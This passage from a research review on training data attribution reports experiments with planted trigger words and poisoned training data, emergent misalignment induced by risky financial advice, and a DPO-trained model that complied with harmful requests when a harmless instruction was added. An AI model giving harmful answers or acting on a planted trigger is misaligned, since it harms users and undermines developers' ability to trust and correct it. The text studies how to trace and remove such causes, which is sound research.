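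The error can also be in the opposite direction. The low-loss penalty may give memorised texts scores that are too low, and correcting for low loss would then raise them. The dominant effect depends on how far the fine-tuning moves the model, and a developer can't assume that the correction is harmless.

It is safer to measure an example's difficulty with a model that didn't train on it, like the reference models in membership inference. A developer could split the training data in half, train a small model on each half and measure every text's loss with the model that didn't see it. This takes only two extra training runs. Near-copies need to stay in the same half, because otherwise the reference model will have learned the text from its copy. Training doesn't change token rarity or length, so controlling for them doesn't require a separate model.

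### Minimal-pair queries

The query itself can introduce confounds. Unlearning the whole sentence "The ferry to Skye leaves from Mallaig" also makes the model worse at predicting words such as "ferry" and "leaves", so texts with these words may score highly even if they have nothing to do with the port. A *minimal pair* is two queries that differ only in the behaviour of interest, such as this sentence and the same sentence ending in "Oban".

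If each port is a single token, everything before it has the same probability in both sentences. Subtracting the two total losses leaves

$$\log p(\text{Mallaig}\mid\text{prefix})-\log p(\text{Oban}\mid\text{prefix}),$$

which equals the difference between the two tokens' logits. A single fine-tune can lower this difference, so there is no need to fine-tune on each sentence separately. The slope with respect to the two logits is always 1 and −1. The query's gradient therefore doesn't shrink as the model becomes more certain, unlike the gradient of the ordinary loss.

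The pair cancels the effects of length, grammar, format and topic in the query. It doesn't cancel the training example's gradient norm, which still multiplies the example's score, so that score also needs placebo correction. Good placebos would be other minimal pairs, such as two opening times for a museum. The hotel advertisement could still score highly, because the two sentences differ partly in the name "Mallaig".

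Nautiyal's adjusted results used a minimal pair and still varied from seed to seed. Another of these tests shows that the wording around the behaviour matters. It compared two targets, one with "QZXBT" placed at the start of a reply and one with "QZXBT" where it occurred in the model's own replies. On the three seeds, the gradient of the trigger word had cosines of −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111 with the first target, and 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 with the second. A minimal pair should therefore start from the model's actual output and change only the words in question.

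The experiment with poisoned science questions also shows how much depends on the choice of query. Li and colleagues ran TracIn with four measures of the same behaviour:

| What TracIn traced | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Loss on the explanation | 0.104 |
| Loss on the whole response | 0.481 |
| Lead of the answer over its strongest rival | 0.782 |
| Logit of the answer | 0.872 |

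The third measure is the closest to a minimal pair. Both measures that focus on the answer did much better than the loss on the whole response, which DABGO uses. But focusing on the answer isn't always best. In a search for training examples with mismatched explanations, a gradient-similarity method scored 0.596 with the loss on the explanation and 0.242 with the answer's lead. A minimal pair can be used to trace only the sources of the difference written into it, not the sources of anything else in the output.

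### Repeated runs

Nautiyal's 95% confidence interval for the cosine method on seed 1 ran from 0.548 to 0.700, but the next set of rollouts gave 0.526. The interval covered only the uncertainty within one set of rollouts. The average across all five sets from the three models was 0.54, with a standard error of about 0.04 if we treat the sets as independent. That is too close to 0.5 to show that the method works. The behaviour also varied, appearing in 100%, 40% and 70% of test replies after identical training.

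Repeating a run is useful only if something relevant varies between runs. Fine-tuning on a single query can be deterministic if dropout and other random features are off. A new seed would then reproduce the same scores, which could make them look more stable than they are. It is better to generate several outputs to the same prompt, reword the query, and, for small models, repeat the original training. Plotting the result against the number of runs, as Wei and colleagues did for the number of random seeds they averaged over, can show when more runs stop helping.

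Averaging over runs reduces noise but not a bias that occurs in every run. The gradient norm did about four times as well as chance on all three seeds in the first BehaviorTrace test, so more seeds would only have made the misleading result look more certain.

### Planted causes and decoys

Researchers can test the whole procedure, including the controls, by planting training examples that cause a behaviour, because they then know which examples the procedure should find. *Decoys*, which resemble the planted examples but don't teach the behaviour, make the test much harder. Yu and colleagues used decoys that copied the wording of the query. Li and colleagues added harmless questions that contained the same trigger in a different context and had correct answers. A method that compares the model's internal representations of texts flagged 21.2% of these harmless examples, about twice as many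 as random selection. TracIn flagged 0.1% when it traced the answer's logit.

These decoys test for shared words. To test for the other confounds, the decoys should be longer and harder than the real causes and have larger gradients, so that a method relying on these properties will pick the decoys. Some of the planted causes should be easy enough for the model to memorise, which would reveal controls that erase real influence. No published test of a loss-change method described here includes such decoys, so this design is a recommendation.

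An attribution method that succeeds with a planted word may not work for ordinary behaviour. Nautiyal notes that simple rules, such as searching for the word, nearly reproduce the correct answer in BehaviorTrace. Attribution would be more useful for behaviour such as flattery, whose sources may be spread across many texts and share no obvious words.

### The order of the controls

We recommend applying the controls in the following order, which settles the query first and leaves the riskiest correction until late.

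| Step | Control | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Try the whole procedure on a planted cause with decoys | Tested, mainly on gradient methods |
| 2 | Write the query as a minimal pair in the model's own wording | Tested on one planted word, with unstable results |
| 3 | Compare with rankings by loss, norm, length and keywords | Norm, fluency and keywords tested on gradient methods |
| 4 | Run placebo queries, check that rankings differ, and compute z-scores | Related corrections tested on music generators |
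| 5 | Use withheld texts to set a threshold | Recommendation |
| 6 | Apply regression or matching to the confounds that remain | Tested for fluency only |
| 7 | Repeat with new outputs and, if possible, new training runs | Tested on gradient methods |

The score itself should use opposed fine-tunes and keep the sign of the loss change. For diffusion models, it should also use matched noise samples. Simple rankings come before placebos because they take little work and may show that there is nothing to explain. Placebos come before withheld texts so that training and withheld texts receive the same correction before anyone sets a threshold. Regression comes after both because it can erase real influence, and because dividing by the gradient norm is unnecessary once the placebo z-score has removed the norm's effect.

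Keeping the raw scores at every step is useful. A text that ranks first before placebo correction and low afterwards may be a garbled page whose loss rises after any change to the model, or a text that influenced nearly everything the model writes, including the answer being studied. Both can have identical scores for the query and for every placebo, and only retraining without the text can distinguish them.

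## Does removing or rewriting the top-scored examples change the model?

The final test of a ranking is to change the training data and retrain the model. Variation between training runs usually hides the effect of changing a single example.

Suppose the query's loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, and removing the page of boat times raises it by 0.06 on average. If we compare $m$ runs with the page and $m$ runs without it, the difference between their average losses has a standard error of $0.10\sqrt{2/m}$. With one run of each kind, that is 0.14, more than twice the effect. With fifty of each, it is 0.02. For a page with a tenth of the influence, the same relative precision takes 5,000 runs of each kind. Every other example also needs its own retrained models, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out.

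*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) avoids retraining for each example by training 400 models on random subsets of the data. Each example is in some subsets and missing from others, so the same models can be used to measure every example's effect. Rankings from separate groups of just 96 models agreed closely. However, the rankings are based on how each text affects the model's performance on that same text, which is usually a much larger effect than the one it has on another text.

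### Influence over a distribution of runs

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that this randomness belongs in the definition of influence. Each training run draws one model from a distribution of possible models, and removing an example changes the distribution. The influence of $z$ is then a measure of the difference between the query's losses with and without it. The simplest measure is the difference in means,

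$$\bar I(z,q)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(q,\theta_{-z})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(q,\theta)\big],$$

where the averages cover the random starting parameters and the random order of the data.

Removing an example can change the losses substantially without changing their mean. Suppose the query's loss is 1.4 in every run with the page of boat times, but 0.9 in half the runs without it and 1.9 in the other half. The mean influence is zero, but removing the page raises the variance from 0 to 0.25. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the losses must move to turn one distribution into the other, is 0.5. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

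A method that fails to predict the outcome of a single leave-one-out retraining may still predict the distribution well. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that influence functions can describe this distribution even when the loss is not convex. If gradient descent runs for long enough and settles into a local minimum, the exact derivative of the run approaches the influence function, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. On a small regression task, their predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. Large language models may stop training well before they reach such a minimum.

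Researchers reduce the noise by removing many examples at once and by using the same starting parameters and data order for both runs. Even then, two good methods can be hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues removed the 128 top-scored examples from a GPT-2 training set of about 232,600. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose by 0.87 with their own method's scores and by 0.90 with LoGra's, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

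Few studies have tested loss-change scores by retraining models. Isonuma and Titov tested UnTrac by leaving out whole datasets, the AbU and MUCS tests used image generators, and the DABGO test used four texts and one small language model. The 2026 experiments described next selected examples using gradients, internal activations or another language model's judgement. They show how removing or rewriting examples can affect a model, but not whether loss changes would select the right examples.

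### Filtering OLMo's fine-tuning data

The most discouraging result comes from Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Alignment Forum, July 2026). They studied OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. They took a version that had finished pretraining and a further stage called mid-training, and fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of OLMo's own fine-tuning data. They chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear during fine-tuning, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, politically liberal answers, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

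They ranked the documents for each behaviour in four ways:

- EK-FAC influence functions.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations.
- A comparison between the changes in activations that fine-tuning caused on the document and on the queries.
- A language model that read each document and judged its likely effect.

The researchers removed the top-scored 10% or 25% of documents, retrained the model, and scored its answers to 100 questions. Except for refusal, these removals mostly did no better than removing random documents. Removing the documents selected by the probe appeared to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model behaved as if fine-tuning had hardly worked.

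The result for validating feelings is especially surprising. Only about 0.2% of the documents combine "valid" with words like "feelings", so a 10% cut could have removed all of them. Yet the retrained model told users their feelings were valid as often as before.

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. The model may learn these behaviours during fine-tuning, from weak signals spread across nearly all the documents. Or it may have learned them earlier, as part of a general assistant persona that almost any fine-tuning data brings out. They favour the second explanation for OLMo 3, whose mid-training data already included material that its developers later reused for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours. When they started from a model without mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better on the two behaviours they tested.

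Refusal, by contrast, didn't increase after training on coding problems alone, but adding the documents that the probe or the language-model judge ranked highest for refusal did increase it. Evidence from both removing and adding documents makes a stronger case that these documents cause the behaviour.

One commenter on the post found the title misleading, and someone accepted in reply that the work isn't relevant to filtering pretraining data. Another commenter questioned the experiment in which Rosser and Lee removed bold markers from training documents without reducing the model's use of bold. This commenter's quick replication suggested that removing the markers did reduce the use of bold if it covered the right documents and not just the coding ones. In the replication, the model used bold in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The commenter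 warned that the replication might contain subtle errors.

Another limitation is the experiment's small scale. The fine-tuned model gave usable answers in the role of an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model. With 100 answers per behaviour, even a fall of 10 percentage points could be due to chance.

### A planted cause

Rosser and Lee also tested their methods on a behaviour whose cause was known. They mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture produces *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on narrow bad advice gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then removed 6,000 documents according to each ranking and retrained the model.

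| Removal | Risky documents left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation comparison | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |

EK-FAC beat random removal by about as much as chance would produce with 800 answers per model. Because it did poorly even when there was a clear cause to find, its failure on OLMo's ordinary behaviours is hard to interpret. The judge and the probe did much better, but all the risky documents were about finance, which made them easy to recognise. The test doesn't show that either method could find the documents that cause a behaviour when those documents have no subject in common.

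The number of risky documents left also doesn't fully explain the results. The activation comparison left more of them than EK-FAC did, but led to misaligned answers half as often. Some risky documents may matter more than others, or the difference may partly reflect variation between training runs.

### Removing the evidence for grammar

Influence functions did much better in an experiment on grammar. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained five models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 15 grammatical phenomena. The tests used minimal pairs, such as a sentence in which "most adults" noticed "themselves" and an ungrammatical version with "herself".

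They ranked the training sentences using EK-FAC, normalised by gradient size as in RelatIF. They set aside sentences that directly contained the phenomenon, to find indirect evidence for it. Then they removed the top 60,000 remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from scratch with the same starting parameters and data order.

Removing the top-scored sentences reduced accuracy on new minimal pairs more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, for every phenomenon and all five models. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences selected by BM25 had less effect, so shared words don't explain the result.

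Removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing the evidence for a different one. Accuracy generally fell most on phenomena that the models had learned poorly, where their preferences may have been easy to change.

Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so the models could not have learned the grammar from earlier training. This may partly explain the contrast with OLMo. The models were also very small, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

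### Tracing a flaw in preference training

Removal can also work on a large model when a behaviour has a more specific cause. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. Its developers trained the model on 378,341 pairs of responses using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the accepted response in each pair to the rejected one. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit, though it had almost never done so before.

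Xiao and Aranguri traced the behaviour as follows:

1. They collected 150 prompts that triggered it, each with a harmful and a harmless response.
2. They ran both responses through the model from before DPO and subtracted the harmless response's average activations from those of the harmful one.
3. They averaged these differences over the 150 prompts to get a single direction, the *probing vector*.
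4. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected response's activations from the accepted response's, then ranked the pairs by the cosine between this difference and the probing vector.

They then repeated the DPO training after removing the top pairs or switching their accepted and rejected labels. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses among 100 responses to each of 120 test prompts. With the data unchanged, the rate was 7.63%.

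| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |
| Probing vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |

The probing vector gave the best result for the largest changes, but LESS and the judge did better when only 3,000 pairs were removed. The reported confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. The results for random removal range from 6.67% to 8.18%, so gaps of about a percentage point may be due to chance, though the fall from 7.63% to 2.86% is much harder to explain that way.

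Many of the top-ranked pairs were mislabelled, with the accepted response complying with a harmful request and the rejected one refusing. These pairs are a plausible cause of the behaviour, so removing them may reduce it. Switching their labels goes further, because each pair then teaches the model to refuse.

Xiao and Aranguri also removed all pairs containing responses from the four source models that were most overrepresented among the top-ranked pairs. In the best case, this lowered the harmful rate to 1.17%, but it removed at least 92,000 pairs, about a quarter of the data. They didn't compare it with removing four source models chosen at random. The study covers only one harmful behaviour in one family of models, so it doesn't establish that probing vectors work in general.

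### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Switching an example's label changes what the model learns from it, instead of just removing the example. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They fine-tuned four models on 64,000 examples and studied *abstention*, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For each model, they used EK-FAC to select the 1,600 highest-scoring examples, which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 lowest-scoring, which should discourage it.

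The selected examples were deleted, given double weight, or kept with only their responses replaced. Deletion and extra weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the responses with statements declining to answer had a much clearer effect. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scored rewritten | Lowest-scored rewritten |
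|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.354 | 0.385 | 0.430 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.475 | 0.476 | 0.561 | 0.632 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.420 | 0.475 | 0.628 | 0.493 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.469 | 0.502 | 0.597 | 0.633 |

The models also declined more questions that they should have answered, though their overall accuracy stayed close to the original.

The difference between deleting and rewriting examples was larger in a test of safety refusals in OLMo2-7B. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the original model had a safety score of 0.841. Deleting the highest-scored examples lowered it to 0.825, while deleting random ones lowered it further, to 0.806. Rewriting the highest-scored examples to comply with requests lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. Which examples were rewritten mattered less on harmful prompts from another benchmark, WildJailbreak, where the score fell from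 0.792 to 0.334 for the highest-scored examples and 0.346 for random ones.

The influence function helps to explain why rewriting can have a larger effect. Replacing example $z$ with a new version $z'$ removes one influence and adds another, so for a small change the query's loss rises by about

$$I(z,q)-I(z',q).$$

Suppose the page of boat times has an influence of 0.06, and we rewrite it to name Oban. If the new page has an influence of −0.20, the query's loss rises by 0.26. Rewriting a page could change the query's loss a lot even if the original page had no influence on it.

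Successful rewriting therefore doesn't confirm the original influence scores. An influence function predicts what happens when the weight of an existing example changes, and those predictions were poor here. The scores did identify examples that were useful to rewrite. In tests on OLMo2-1B, rewriting examples selected by EK-FAC had a larger lasting effect than rewriting those selected by loss, gradient norm or several other attribution methods, so difficulty and large gradients don't explain the advantage.

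The sign of the score was less informative. Rewriting the examples at either end of the ranking to encourage abstention increased abstention in all four models. Luo and colleagues found that both ends contained examples related to unanswerable questions, which suggests that the scores identified relevant prompts better than they predicted the effects of the original responses.

### Why removal may have no effect

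Removing the top-scored examples may fail to change the model because the scores were wrong. This may have happened with EK-FAC in Rosser and Lee's experiment, since EK-FAC also did poorly on the planted cause.

The behaviour may also have **many redundant sources**. Removing 30 of the 40 pages that name Mallaig might change nothing if the other 10 are enough to teach the model the answer. Redundancy can also make the sources harder to find. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, redundancy hurt attribution more than adding new facts did.

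Researchers can test for redundancy by removing progressively larger groups of examples or by training on separate parts of the data. Rosser and Lee ran a test of this kind by fine-tuning on only the coding data. Most of the behaviours still appeared, so the non-coding documents weren't necessary for them. The experiment can't show whether the signals for these behaviours were spread throughout the fine-tuning data or the model had learned the behaviours before fine-tuning. If the model had learned them earlier, their original sources weren't among the documents that the methods ranked.

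Finally, **the intervention may have been too weak**. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's abstention rate from 0.30 to 0.47, and each selected example contributes five times as much to the increase as the average example. If contributions are additive, deleting the selected examples, which make up 2.5% of the data, removes 12.5% of the increase, or about 0.02. Variation between training runs could easily hide a change that small, even if the selection was good.

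Removing more examples, or rewriting them, can reveal effects that a small deletion misses. When Luo and colleagues changed 800, 1,600 and 3,200 examples, the effect of rewriting generally grew with the number of examples, while the effect of deletion showed no consistent trend. The selected examples were therefore probably relevant, but it is unclear whether deletion failed because of redundancy, a weak intervention or inaccurate influence estimates.

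The same ambiguity applies to loss-change scores, because the retraining tests of UnTrac, AbU, MUCS and DABGO only removed data. To test whether loss changes also identify pages that are useful to edit, one could rewrite the top-ranked pages to name Oban and compare the result with making the same change to random ferry pages.
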